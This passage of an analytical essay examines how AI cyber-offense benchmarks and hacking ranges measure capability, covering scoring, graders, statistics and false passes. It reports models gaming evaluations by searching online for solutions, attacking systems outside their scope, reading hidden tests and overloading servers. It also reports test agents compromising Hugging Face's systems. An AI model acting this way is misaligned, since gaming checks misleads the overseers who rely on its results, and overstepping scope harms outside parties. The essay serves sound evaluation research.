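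A marker file is weaker proof than ExploitBench's renamed thread. The agent knows the file's name in advance, and an attacker who could write files to a host but not run commands on it might leave the same marker. The rules exclude markers that an agent places through the software running the simulation.

Liu and colleagues tested six combinations of a model and a coding tool, with a limit of two hours per task. GPT-5.5 in Codex did best on both parts. The table shows its average success rate over three runs and, in brackets, the share of targets on which at least one run succeeded.

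| What the agent knew | Web flaws exploited | Success in the ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Starting addresses only | 16.1% (28.2%) | 31.7% (43.9%) |
| Also which pages had flaws, or a map of the network | 32.1% (47.3%) | 32.5% (43.9%) |
| Also the type of each flaw, or specific weaknesses in the network | 33.0% (43.6%) | 46.3% (68.3%) |

On the web applications, GPT-5.5 mainly had trouble finding the flawed pages, and its success rate doubled when it was told where they were. In the ranges, a network map hardly helped, but a list of weaknesses did. A developer could therefore report anything from 32% to 68% for the same model and ranges. The right figure depends on how much the attacker in the red line is assumed to know already.

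Claude Opus 4.7 came second without hints, with 14.5% on the web applications and 15.0% in the ranges. Its score in the ranges leaves out 12 trials in which the model refused to continue. Leaving them out is reasonable for measuring ability, but it would overstate what an ordinary user could get from the model.

In one failed task on the ranges, agents took over a company wiki but did not search it systematically for the passwords that would have led them further. A test of single exploits would miss this weakness. Liu and colleagues also gave the task to PentestGPT-V2, a tool designed for security testing, and it failed.

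Some of the ranges include antivirus software, or a simulated defender that reacts to repeated failed logins and noisy scans. When antivirus software removed a malicious file, agents could often alter it and regain access. They also kept setting off decoys and leaving warnings in the logs, which might have alerted a real security team. Markers don't measure this, since they record only that an agent got in.

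### The Last Ones

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the network as four subnetworks with about 20 hosts. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the whole attack, but this is not a recorded completion time.

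In the April tests, each model could use up to 100 million tokens (the units of text that models read and write) per attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview completed 22 on average and became the first model to finish, doing so in three of its 10 attempts. Those three attempts account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps. The other seven averaged only about 18, slightly more than Opus 4.6's average, so much of Mythos Preview's lead came from the attempts it finished.

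Results changed within weeks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the range in six of 10 attempts, though 10 attempts are too few to estimate such rates precisely. GPT-5.5 finished in three of 10. The institute had first reported two of 10 for GPT-5.5, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on the range, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, as The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reported. GLM-5.2, whose parameters anyone can download, got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was less than seven months older.

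The range is easier than many real networks. It has no active defenders or defensive tools, and models are not penalized for triggering alerts. The attack also starts with the intruder already inside the network, and the testers planted the weaknesses that lead to the goal. AISI therefore limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks, and said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended ones. Three completions are enough to show that a model has crossed a red line about an autonomous attack on any company network, but they don't test a red line about hardened networks.

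### Choosing the milestones

If testers recorded only completed attacks, Opus 4.6 and a model that failed at the first step would both score zero on The Last Ones. Partial credit separates them and can also give early warning, since Opus 4.6 was getting halfway through the attack before any model finished it.

Scoring partial progress requires someone to decide what counts as progress and how much weight each step gets. An average of 22 steps out of 32 gives every step equal weight, although one step might be a routine scan and another the theft of an administrator's password. An attack that stops after 22 steps may have done serious damage or none.

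The choice of weights can determine which model looks more dangerous. Suppose agent A gains user-level control of six hosts, while agent B gains full control of three. If user-level control earns one point and full control earns one more, both agents score six. If full control earns three extra points, B scores higher, by 12 to six. If it earns only half a point extra, A scores higher, by six to 4.5. The markers are the same in all three cases, and no program can determine which weights are right.

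Scoring weights also influence what agents do. Liu and colleagues told their agents that scoring was "breadth-first", so reaching more hosts would usually earn more points than taking full control of one. An agent that followed this advice might abandon a valuable host that a real intruder would stay to exploit.

Even combining several ranges involves such a choice. Liu and colleagues describe their scores as averages over the eight ranges, but the single-run scores are all multiples of 1/41, so they probably pooled 41 targets. Pooling gives a range with six targets twice the weight of a range with three.

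Checkpoints taken from a known solution can penalize an agent that finds another route. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) took checkpoints from published solutions to 10 hacking challenges and used a model to judge from the logs which ones each agent had reached. The best of 10 models reached 35% of the checkpoints on average. This method gives more detail than counting captured flags, but it again relies on a grader's judgment.

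Irregular gets some of the same detail from the test environment. In one phone test, the company installed an app with a distinctive name that a web browser has no legitimate way to learn. If the name appears in a model's reasoning while it attacks through the browser, the model has probably obtained information from outside the browser, even if it never reaches the final goal. Experts still interpret partial results that such markers don't resolve.

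A low partial score can also hide abilities that the model never had a chance to use. AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in ordinary office systems before reaching the equipment, so its failure gave little evidence about its ability to carry out industrial attacks. The newer version completed the range in three of 10 attempts. GLM-5.2 stalled after step 11 of The Last Ones, and AISI says it cannot tell from the record whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

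### Counting stolen money

Money offers a common unit that seems to make milestones unnecessary. Cheng and colleagues used it in SCONE-bench, which tests attacks on smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold digital currency and pay it out under fixed rules. The updated version contains 12 contracts whose real exploits became public after the tested models' training data ended. A model has to find the flaw and steal the funds in a simulation. The score is then:

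total = sum over contracts of (tokens stolen × dollar price of the token on the day of the real theft)

Each model had eight attempts per contract, and only its best attempt counted. Mythos Preview stole $35 million in simulated funds, about $15 million more than the next-best model. It was also the only model to exploit all 12 contracts.

If two models exploit the same flaw, a count gives each one point, even if one takes a few thousand dollars and the other takes nearly everything in the contract. The dollar total reflects that difference. Cheng and colleagues found that newer models got more money out of a given exploit. The count also cannot go above 12, while the dollar total can still rise as long as a model leaves some funds behind.

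However, the dollar total depends heavily on how much money the exploited contracts held. A model that exploited 11 contracts holding $100,000 each would score $1.1 million, while a model that exploited a single contract holding $15 million would score almost 14 times as much. The second model might have found only one easy flaw in a contract that happened to hold a lot of money. A rise in a token's price could also raise the score without any improvement in the model's skill.

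Mythos Preview's lead shows how far the count of exploited contracts and the dollar total can diverge. Cheng and colleagues attribute the lead largely to no other model having exploited every contract. If the runner-up had missed only one, it would have trailed by 8% on the count and by 43% in dollars. The team also reports that simulated revenue has doubled every 0.7 months for Anthropic's models since Claude Opus 4.5. With only 12 contracts, one or two large ones can drive such a trend, so it does not establish that the danger doubles every three weeks.

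Converting stolen tokens into dollars probably overstates what a thief would keep, since selling many tokens at once tends to lower their price. Many attacks that red lines concern, such as shutting down a hospital's computers, have no obvious dollar value.

Dollars are therefore the better measure for a narrow claim about how much digital currency a model could steal, provided the developer also reports the number of contracts and the share of the money that came from the largest one. The number of contracts is less misleading for comparing the hacking skill of two models, but neither figure is a general measure of danger.

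### Attacks with no planted route

The Last Ones and SCONE-bench contain weaknesses that their designers knew about. AISI built a harder range, Zero Energy, without planting any route to the goal. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network whose security design had passed a review. The model has to recover the stored, scrambled form of the main administrator's password for the research systems. Testers can compare the recovered value with the real one, so the goal works as an oracle even though nobody knows the route in advance.

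The institute spent five months on the range and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both Astra models had solved it in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, with one further run cut short by a technical fault. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had led on The Last Ones in July, failed every time, so finishing that older range evidently did not predict success against a better-protected network.

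Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The models still had no passwords. The runs therefore show that the models could take over the research systems from partly inside the network, but not that they could have got in from outside.

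Zero Energy also lacked some defenses. Its computers ran automatic protection, but no security team watched for intruders, and the testers had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it worked poorly in the simulation. They had also disabled the models' safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped review the design, warned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team.

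Irregular has models attack real products, including phones, routers, databases and widely used software. The company sets the goal and the starting position but does not plant flaws or say where to look. It uses a hidden flag to confirm success. On up-to-date software, a model cannot pass by recalling a published solution, because the flaw it needs has not been published. Irregular also includes older versions with known flaws, and labels them separately because they test a different ability.

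When testers don't know of a working attack route, a model's failure is hard to interpret. The model may lack skill, or the product may have no flaw that anyone could reach from that starting point. Irregular therefore judges models on the whole set of challenges instead of any single one. Testers who plant a flaw know that the task is possible and roughly how hard it is. Irregular has to predict each challenge's difficulty from features such as the programming language and how closely experts have already examined the code, then revise its estimate after seeing what models achieve.

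These tests are also harder to repeat. Updates remove some flaws and introduce others, and once a flaw becomes public, the same challenge no longer tests whether a model can discover it. Irregular records the exact versions and settings of each test in a dated snapshot. It compares models only when they ran on the same snapshot at the same time, since even an unchanged snapshot gets easier as information about its flaws spreads. A regulator could not use a score from June to check in September whether a newer model had improved, and would have to rerun the older model alongside the newer one.

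While attacking ComfyUI, a popular image-generation program, GPT-5.5 found a previously unknown flaw that let an attacker write files outside the intended folder. Liu and colleagues confirmed the flaw by hand, but it did not count toward the model's score because the grader recognizes only listed flaws. This finding is more relevant to a red line about discovering unknown flaws in widely used software than all the listed flaws the model exploited.

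Such findings need confirmation from the people who maintain the software. A flag captured on the testers' copy does not show that the flaw is new, that it affects the versions and settings people use, or that the maintainers consider it a flaw. Irregular says its models' first discoveries are going through responsible disclosure, in which researchers report a flaw privately so the vendor can fix it before the details become public. Until then, outsiders have to rely largely on the tester's word.

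## What a captured flag does not show

A correct flag is strong evidence that a secret left the place where the testers hid it, but weaker evidence that the model has the ability the test was meant to measure. The model may have taken an unintended route, such as a flaw nobody asked it to use. The answer may have leaked, perhaps because a contestant posted it online after an earlier competition. Or the testers may have weakened the target by switching off defenses that real users leave on.

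An unintended route or a leaked answer can lead to a false pass, in which the model is scored as successful without using the capability the test was meant to show. With a weakened target, the model does use the capability, but against something easier than most attackers would face. ExploitGym, which places a small helper program next to the flag, provides the most detailed figures on unintended routes and weakened targets.

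### ExploitGym's two conditions for success

In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 898 real software flaws and asked them to turn each one into a working attack. Of these, 520 come from 161 "userspace" projects (ordinary software that runs outside the core of the operating system), 185 from V8, and 193 from the Linux kernel, the core that controls the rest of the system. Developers had already fixed all of them. For each flaw, an agent had two hours and was given the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but by default not the patch.

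The agent attacks a separate target that holds a fresh flag, which the software's ordinary functions cannot reach. In the userspace and V8 tasks, the agent has to start the helper program that reads the flag. In the kernel tasks, the flag is on a storage device that even a process with administrator rights inside its restricted area cannot open, so the agent has to break out of that area. Wang and colleagues also closed some trivial routes by leaving out programs that already let any user run system commands and by removing the file-reading functions from the test version of V8.

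To count, an exploit must capture the flag and then pass a check by a second model, which examines the record of the run to decide whether the exploit used the assigned flaw. An exploit fails this check if it relied on a different, easier flaw or reproduced a known public exploit.

### Three counts for the same model

For the main runs, Wang and colleagues switched off standard defenses such as V8's sandbox and the random placement of code and data in memory. They then repeated the successful tasks with the defenses on. This gives three counts for each model.

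| Model | Flags captured | Assigned flaw used | Share of flags | Successful with defenses on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69% | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 57% | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 83% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 42% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 67% | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 36% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 78% | 0 |

Anthropic could therefore report that Mythos Preview succeeded on 25%, 17% or 5% of the 898 flaws, depending on how it defined success. The definition also affects the comparison between models. Mythos Preview captured only 8% more flags than GPT-5.5, but it exploited 31% more of the assigned flaws and had more than twice as many successes with the defenses on.

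Of Mythos Preview's 45 successes against defended targets, 25 were in userspace software, 17 in V8 and three in the Linux kernel. GPT-5.5 had 10, three and eight, respectively, so it led on the kernel, as it had by 22 to 12 without the defenses. Wang and colleagues regard kernel successes as an especially important sign of advanced ability, because the kernel is harder to predict and debug than ordinary programs.

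One of the V8 tasks shows how a weakened target can affect a result. GPT-5.4 received an input that crashed a debugging version of V8 but caused only a harmless error in the normal version. It developed this input into an exploit that ran code on the normal version and captured the flag. It could not have memorized the solution from reports of the flaw, because they appeared after its training data ended. When the team turned the defenses back on, GPT-5.4 no longer succeeded. The flag was good evidence of skill, but it did not show that GPT-5.4 could use this flaw against an ordinary browser.

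The count with defenses on is also incomplete, because the team repeated only the tasks on which a model had exploited the assigned flaw. It did not test whether Mythos Preview's other 69 break-ins, or GPT-5.5's other 90, would have worked against the defenses. Mythos Preview could therefore break into at least 45 of the defended targets, and GPT-5.5 at least 21. If the untested break-ins had succeeded at the same rate as the tested ones, the totals would be about 65 and 37. This is a rough estimate, since a different flaw may be easier or harder to exploit once the defenses are on.

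These results date from May 2026, and newer models have overtaken them. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports a pass rate of 24.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol under the same two-hour limit, compared with 15.1% for GPT-5.5, but does not specify whether a flag alone counts as a pass. The difference is large, because 24.9% is about 224 flaws, roughly level with Mythos Preview's 226 flags but far above its 157 successes. OpenAI probably used the stricter count, since its 15.1% for GPT-5.5 is much closer to the 13% that Wang and colleagues found for assigned flaws than to the 23% they found for flags.

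### Which count a red line should use

Wang and colleagues chose the count of assigned flaws as their main result. Real software often contains several flaws, some much easier to exploit than the assigned one, and a model's training data may describe flaws in older versions. Counting only the assigned flaw keeps the comparison between models controlled and helps developers who want to know how serious a particular flaw is.

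These are good reasons for a benchmark, but they matter less for a red line. Which flaw an intruder used to take over a server makes little difference to the company that owns it. A red line against models that can break into widely used software should therefore count a break-in through any flaw. By that standard, the judge's second condition removes 69 of Mythos Preview's break-ins and 90 of GPT-5.5's for a reason unrelated to the danger.

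Some unintended routes may be more worrying than the intended ones, because the agents found flaws as well as exploiting them. In most of the cases the team examined, the agent noticed a more powerful flaw nearby while studying the assigned one and switched to it. More rarely, the agent decided that the assigned flaw was unusable and searched for others by reading the source code or, in a few runs, by running automated tests with many inputs. ExploitGym's main count does not credit this work.

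OpenAI treated a similar discovery as evidence of capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that when the company tested GPT-6 Astra on 20 recent V8 flaws, the model found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. OpenAI reported this while explaining why it concluded that Astra meets its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model can meet that threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help, so the unplanned discovery was more relevant than success on an assigned flaw would have been.

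An unintended route can also be much less impressive. In the ExploitBench run described earlier, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw but got full credit by recalling another one from an old version of V8. Discovered and remembered flaws can both lead to a correct flag, and ExploitGym's unintended break-ins may include both. Testers would have to separate them for a red line about unknown flaws, but not for one about attacks on out-of-date computers, where a remembered flaw works just as well.

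The best count for a general red line about breaking into software would be the number of flags captured by any route with the defenses on, which ExploitGym does not report. Of the three available counts, the 226 flags are the safest basis for an early warning, and the 45 successes against defended targets are the safest basis for claiming that a model has already crossed the line. The remaining count, 157, mainly measures skill on assigned flaws.

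In the tests on real products in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model isn't assigned a particular flaw to exploit. Any route to the goal counts, so nobody has to decide afterward whether the model took the intended one. A leaked answer could still invalidate the result.

### How accurate the judges were

ExploitGym had two judges, GPT-5.5 running in Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. To check them, two of the benchmark's authors separately examined 59 runs that had captured a flag and labeled whether each exploit had triggered the assigned flaw. They then resolved their disagreements and excluded one run that both were unsure about. Of the remaining 58 runs, 30 had used the assigned flaw and 28 had not.

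The GPT-5.5 judge agreed with the human label on all 58 runs, for a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 1.00. The Claude judge agreed on 56, for a kappa of 0.931. Both results are much better than those from the danger ratings in cyber.

In the actual scoring, Wang and colleagues accepted a verdict if both judges agreed and otherwise asked human reviewers to decide. The judges agreed on 294 of 313 captured flags (93.9%), and the reviewers decided the other 19. This count excludes another 262 flags captured in the runs with Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, which the team carried out with Anthropic. Only the Claude judge assessed those flags.

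Mythos Preview's 157 successes therefore depend on a single judge from the same company. In the validation sample, that judge's only two mistakes were counting exploits of unrelated flaws as successes. The sample had 28 such exploits, so the error rate was about 7%. At that rate, about five of the 157 successes would be wrong. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 24%, which would reduce the 157 to about 135. That is still more than GPT-5.5's 120, so the lack of a second judge probably did not change the order.

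Even a perfect result on 58 runs does not prove that a judge is perfect, because a judge that errs on 5% of runs would still have about a one-in-20 chance of getting all 58 right. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a case from outside cybersecurity in which researchers adjusted a model judge on 15 code folders until it matched human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 code repositories, it matched only 51.9% of the time. Small samples are most misleading when researchers use the same cases to improve a judge and to report how good it is.

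These results limit the claim that outcome checks remove opinion from the score. Comparing a submitted flag with the real one requires no opinion, but ExploitGym's main count also depends on judges and reviewers, whose verdicts reduced GPT-5.5's total from 210 to 120. Still, they answer a narrower question than someone rating danger does. They decide which flaw an exploit used, a factual matter that a reviewer can usually settle from the code and the record of the run. Anyone who distrusts the judges can use the flag count, which their verdicts do not affect.

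### Leaked answers and overloaded servers

In late 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, searched its records for false passes. According to Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, CAISI built a tool that uses a language model to search transcripts of past tests, and staff then reviewed the successful cases the tool reported.

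The center found leaked answers in its results on Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from past hacking competitions. Contestants and organizers have posted solutions to many of these challenges online. According to CAISI, GPT-5 passed three times by finding a solution or the flag on the internet, and OpenAI's earlier model o3 did so once. The center also found that agents had taken one flag from a configuration file, where someone had included it by accident. All these flags were correct, so a program that compares strings would accept them.

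CVE-Bench tests whether a model can use a known flaw in a web application to cause a specified effect on a server, such as creating a file or making the server stop responding. The grader checks only for the effect. In the center's own version of the benchmark, several models made the server stop responding by overloading it with data instead of exploiting the flaw they were given, so the result gave no evidence that they could exploit it.

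Hamin and Edelman report successes of this kind in at least 0.3% of the Cybench transcripts and at least 4.8% of the CVE-Bench transcripts. The true rates could be higher because the tool may have missed cases. The difference is probably due to the oracles, since a server can stop responding for many reasons but few ordinary events produce a long secret string. The models tested are now old, so these results are better evidence of how tests can fail than of how often current models exploit the failures.

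Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. Every model in the review tried to guess a flag on at least one of the 40 Cybench tasks, and none guessed correctly. Some models edited their own copy of the target's source code to make it easier to attack, but the edits had no effect on the real target.

CAISI's definition of cheating covers more than broken rules. In its *Background*, the center argues that a measurement loses validity when a solution goes against the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model broke a stated rule or should have known better. It adds that loopholes make comparisons unfair to models that follow the spirit of the instructions. ExploitGym's unintended break-ins could all count as cheating under this definition, even though some took more skill than the assigned task. The definition suits a test of one specific ability better than a red line about break-ins in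 general.

Under the UK AISI's narrower definition, a model cheats if it takes a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or prohibited by the rules. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had checked attempted such shortcuts in some of its cyber tests. Common examples were searching the internet for solutions and attacking systems other than the target. The testers had not prompted any model to do this.

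This finding is about attempts, not successes. AISI manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability results, and to the best of its knowledge no undetected shortcut has inflated them. A language model counted the attempts by monitoring the transcripts. Staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on known examples, but it may still have missed some attempts, so the rates are minimums. Neither asking the models about their behavior nor reading their written reasoning reliably detected the attempts.

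More capable models did not clearly attempt more shortcuts. AISI suggests that ability alone does not explain the differences between models, and that training has a substantial influence. CAISI cites earlier research by Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic that found higher rates among more capable models. That research used tasks with no legitimate solution, which may partly explain why the findings differ.

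### One set of runs, three time horizons

Prohibited shortcuts can make a result almost impossible to interpret even when testers detect many of them. The clearest case comes from software engineering tests, not cyber tests. METR, a research organization that evaluates advanced AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time (METR, 2026). The test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

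Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model that METR had tested with its standard agent software. In some runs, it obtained hidden tests or hidden code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways from the same runs.

| Treatment of runs that broke the rules | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (the usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
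| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Results can differ widely depending on how testers count runs that break the rules. Suppose a model attempts 10 long tasks. It completes two properly, fails three and breaks the rules on five. If the testers count the five rule-breaking runs as failures, the success rate is 20%. If they leave them out, it is two out of five, or 40%. If they count them as successes, it is 70%. Only the last method puts the model above the 50% mark for tasks of that length.

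Each method makes a different assumption about what the model could have done within the rules. Counting the runs as failures assumes that it could not have solved those tasks properly, which may be too pessimistic. Counting them as successes assumes that it could have, but there is no evidence for this. Leaving them out assumes that the remaining tasks are representative. In Sol's case, leaving them out left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which helps explain why the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work.

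METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement, and it notes that the wording of the prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model breaks the rules. It still concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, relying on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This conclusion may well be right, but it was an expert judgment, and the outcome check contributed little to it.

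A model that breaks into hidden files during a coding test may have shown some of the hacking ability that a cyber red line is about, even though it has not shown that it can write the program. Testers who discard such a run as invalid should therefore still check whether it is evidence for another claim.

### Remedies and their limits

The most direct way to correct for a weakened target is to repeat the test with normal defenses on, as Wang and colleagues did. Unintended routes and leaked answers require other measures.

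Isolation means cutting the agent off from everything except the target and the tools it needs. ExploitGym blocks all outside connections except those for installing software and building V8. This prevents an agent from searching for published solutions, but even a short list of permitted sites can give it access to one. In a coding benchmark, CAISI found that o3 had used ordinary installation tools to download a newer, already fixed version of the software it was supposed to repair. Isolation also doesn't stop a model from using solutions it remembers from training. And it makes a test less realistic, because a real attacker can read whatever has been published about a flaw.

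Isolating a test has to protect outsiders as well as keep the score valid. In July 2026, OpenAI agents running ExploitGym compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says the incident led it to strengthen its safeguards.

Testers can also keep their tasks private, so that nobody can post the solutions and developers cannot train on them by accident. OpenAI's internal set of 20 recent V8 flaws is one example. But outsiders cannot inspect private tasks or repeat the test, and a private test can still have a poor grader. The version of CVE-Bench in which models overloaded the servers was not public and included some private tasks.

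An easier safeguard is to generate a new flag for every environment, as ExploitGym does, so that a flag from an old write-up no longer works. But the write-up may still explain how to get the new flag, and a new flag in an exposed configuration file is as easy to read as an old one. New flags also do not prevent unintended routes. All 90 of GPT-5.5's unintended break-ins on ExploitGym produced a new and correct flag.

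Transcript review can reveal how a model got the flag, which a string comparison cannot. Hamin and Edelman recommend using language models to search the transcripts because people cannot read all of them. The search can miss cases, and AISI warns that checking transcripts delays its results and that its methods may become less effective as models improve. Review also brings back human or model judgment. Reviewers usually answer a factual question, as ExploitGym's judges did, but someone has to decide which routes the test was supposed to allow.

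Benchmark developers can close a loophole once reviewers find it. *CVE-Bench v2.0*, by Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, describes two main repairs to the public version of their benchmark. In three tasks, the agent was supposed to make a web application contact a forbidden server. The old grader checked only whether anyone had contacted the server, so agents could pass by contacting it themselves. The developers became suspicious when an agent based on GPT-4o, a fairly weak model, kept passing one of the more complex tasks. The server now accepts connections only from the web application, and success rates have fallen by up to 10%.

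The other main repair affected nine tasks in which the agent had to extract data from a database. The old grader searched the database's log for a command that makes the database pause, a common sign of this type of attack. But the command could appear in the log without having run. Agents now have to produce data from a specified part of the database, and success rates have fallen by up to 32.5%. Zhu and colleagues also corrected two tasks that had counted a failed login as a successful attack, and one that had let agents open an administrator's page without a password.

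A drop of up to 32.5% shows how much a faulty oracle can exaggerate a model's ability while its results still look objective. Zhu and colleagues expect that subtler faults may emerge as agents improve. Repairs also make it harder to follow progress over time, because scores from the old and new versions are not comparable.

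## What a pass proves and what a failure leaves open

Fixing a grader makes its passes more trustworthy, but a failure is ambiguous even when the grader is perfect. If a model takes over a server by a valid route, and testers can get it to do so again, it can do that task under those conditions. If it fails 50 times, it might still succeed on the next attempt, or with better tools.

This asymmetry applies to claims about whether a model can do something at all, not to claims about how often it succeeds. Ten failures in ten attempts, for example, are good evidence against the claim that a model succeeds at least half the time. Many red lines concern what a model can do, while most test results are success rates, so a low rate can look more reassuring than it is.

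### How far one result moves the odds

Suppose a capable model passes a test in 5% of attempts, while an incapable one gets a false pass in 0.1%. The capable model is then 50 times as likely to pass, so a pass multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 50. A failure multiplies them by only 0.95/0.999, or about 0.95, because even a capable model usually fails. It would take about 78 failures to offset one pass. If a poor grader raised the false-pass rate to 4.8%, an incapable model would pass almost as often as a capable one, and a pass would barely change the odds.

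Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the general formula for a run of failures:

change in odds = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

Here q₁ is the probability that a capable model passes, q₀ is the probability that an incapable one does, and n is the number of independent attempts. If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, a single failure divides the odds that the model is capable by nine. If q₁ is 0.9 but q₀ is 0.85, five failures divide those odds by only 7.6, because an incapable model is almost as likely to pass as a capable one. A failure is therefore informative only on a test that capable models usually pass and incapable ones usually fail.

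Testers can estimate q₁ with a positive control, a model they already know has the ability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often the test detects the ability. ExploitBench contains a rough substitute. In its main runs, Claude Mythos Preview executed code on 18 of the 41 flaws, so those 18 were exploitable in that setup. Another model's failure on one of them is more informative than its failure on one of the other 23, where no model executed code.

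### Intervals for small numbers of runs

Tests of whole attacks are expensive, so testers often run them only about 10 times. Mythos Preview's first result on The Last Ones was three completions in 10 attempts. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. A model at the lower limit would have a 2.5% chance of three or more completions in 10 attempts, and a model at the upper limit would have the same chance of three or fewer.

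The newer version's six completions in 10 attempts give an interval of about 26% to 88%. The two intervals overlap too much for these results alone to establish an improvement. But neither interval includes zero, so both support the claim that the model can complete the range. Even GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 completions in 12 attempts on Zero Energy are compatible with a true rate as low as about 74%.

When a model never succeeds, the useful number is an upper bound. For zero successes in 41 tasks, the one-sided 95% bound is the rate p at which 41 failures in a row would have a probability of 5%:

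(1 − p)⁴¹ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/41) ≈ 0.07

The rule of three, a quick approximation, divides 3 by the number of tasks and gives a bound of 7.3%. A tester would need 299 failures and no successes to lower the bound to 1%, and 2,995 to lower it to 0.1%.

GPT-5.5 got this result for code execution in ExploitBench's main runs, but when it ran in Codex it succeeded on one of the 41 flaws, or 2.4%, which is well within the bound. It would therefore have been wrong to conclude from the main runs' accurate report of no successes that GPT-5.5 could not execute code.

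The 7% bound also assumes that the tasks are independent draws from the population of interest, and benchmark tasks rarely are. ExploitBench uses only known flaws in V8, so a bound calculated from them does not apply to flaws in the Linux kernel or to unreported flaws. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, describes a benchmark as one sample from a larger domain, so another sample would rank the models somewhat differently. Many benchmarks fall short of that description because their designers select tasks for which they can build a check. Kaur points out that a test with no safety failures puts no limit on the failure rate in real use unless something links the test cases to real ones, because the harm could be concentrated in cases that the test almost never includes.

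Repeated runs on the same task add less information than new tasks do. The main runs gave each model three attempts at each of the 41 flaws, or 123 in total. If all 123 were independent, zero successes would lower the bound to 2.4%. If the three attempts at a flaw always had the same outcome, the bound would stay at 7%. Statisticians estimate the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

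In this formula, m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between them. With three runs and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 2, so 123 runs are equivalent to about 62 independent ones. Kaur treats this effective number as a rough guide and recommends calculating the interval from a statistical model of the correlation.

Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single bad one. Kaur's example uses 520 prompts to compare a harm rate of 1% with a rate of 0.5%. Zero harmful outputs then carry about 1.4 times as much evidence as one harmful output. The arithmetic is right, but a 1% rate predicts about five harmful outputs, so finding only one also favors the lower rate, and the example compares two reassuring results. It also concerns only how often a model produces harm. Kaur agrees that a reproduced harmful output settles whether the model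 can produce harm at all, which no number of clean results can do.

### Why the attempt budget belongs in the red line

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
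| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 39% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 99% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 30% | 97% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A model that fails 19 times in 20 has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. Suppose a red line forbids releasing a model that can break into a hardened server, but doesn't specify a number of attempts. Two developers could both follow this rule if one tested the model once and reported that it failed to break in, while the other tested the same model 50 times and reported that it crossed the line.

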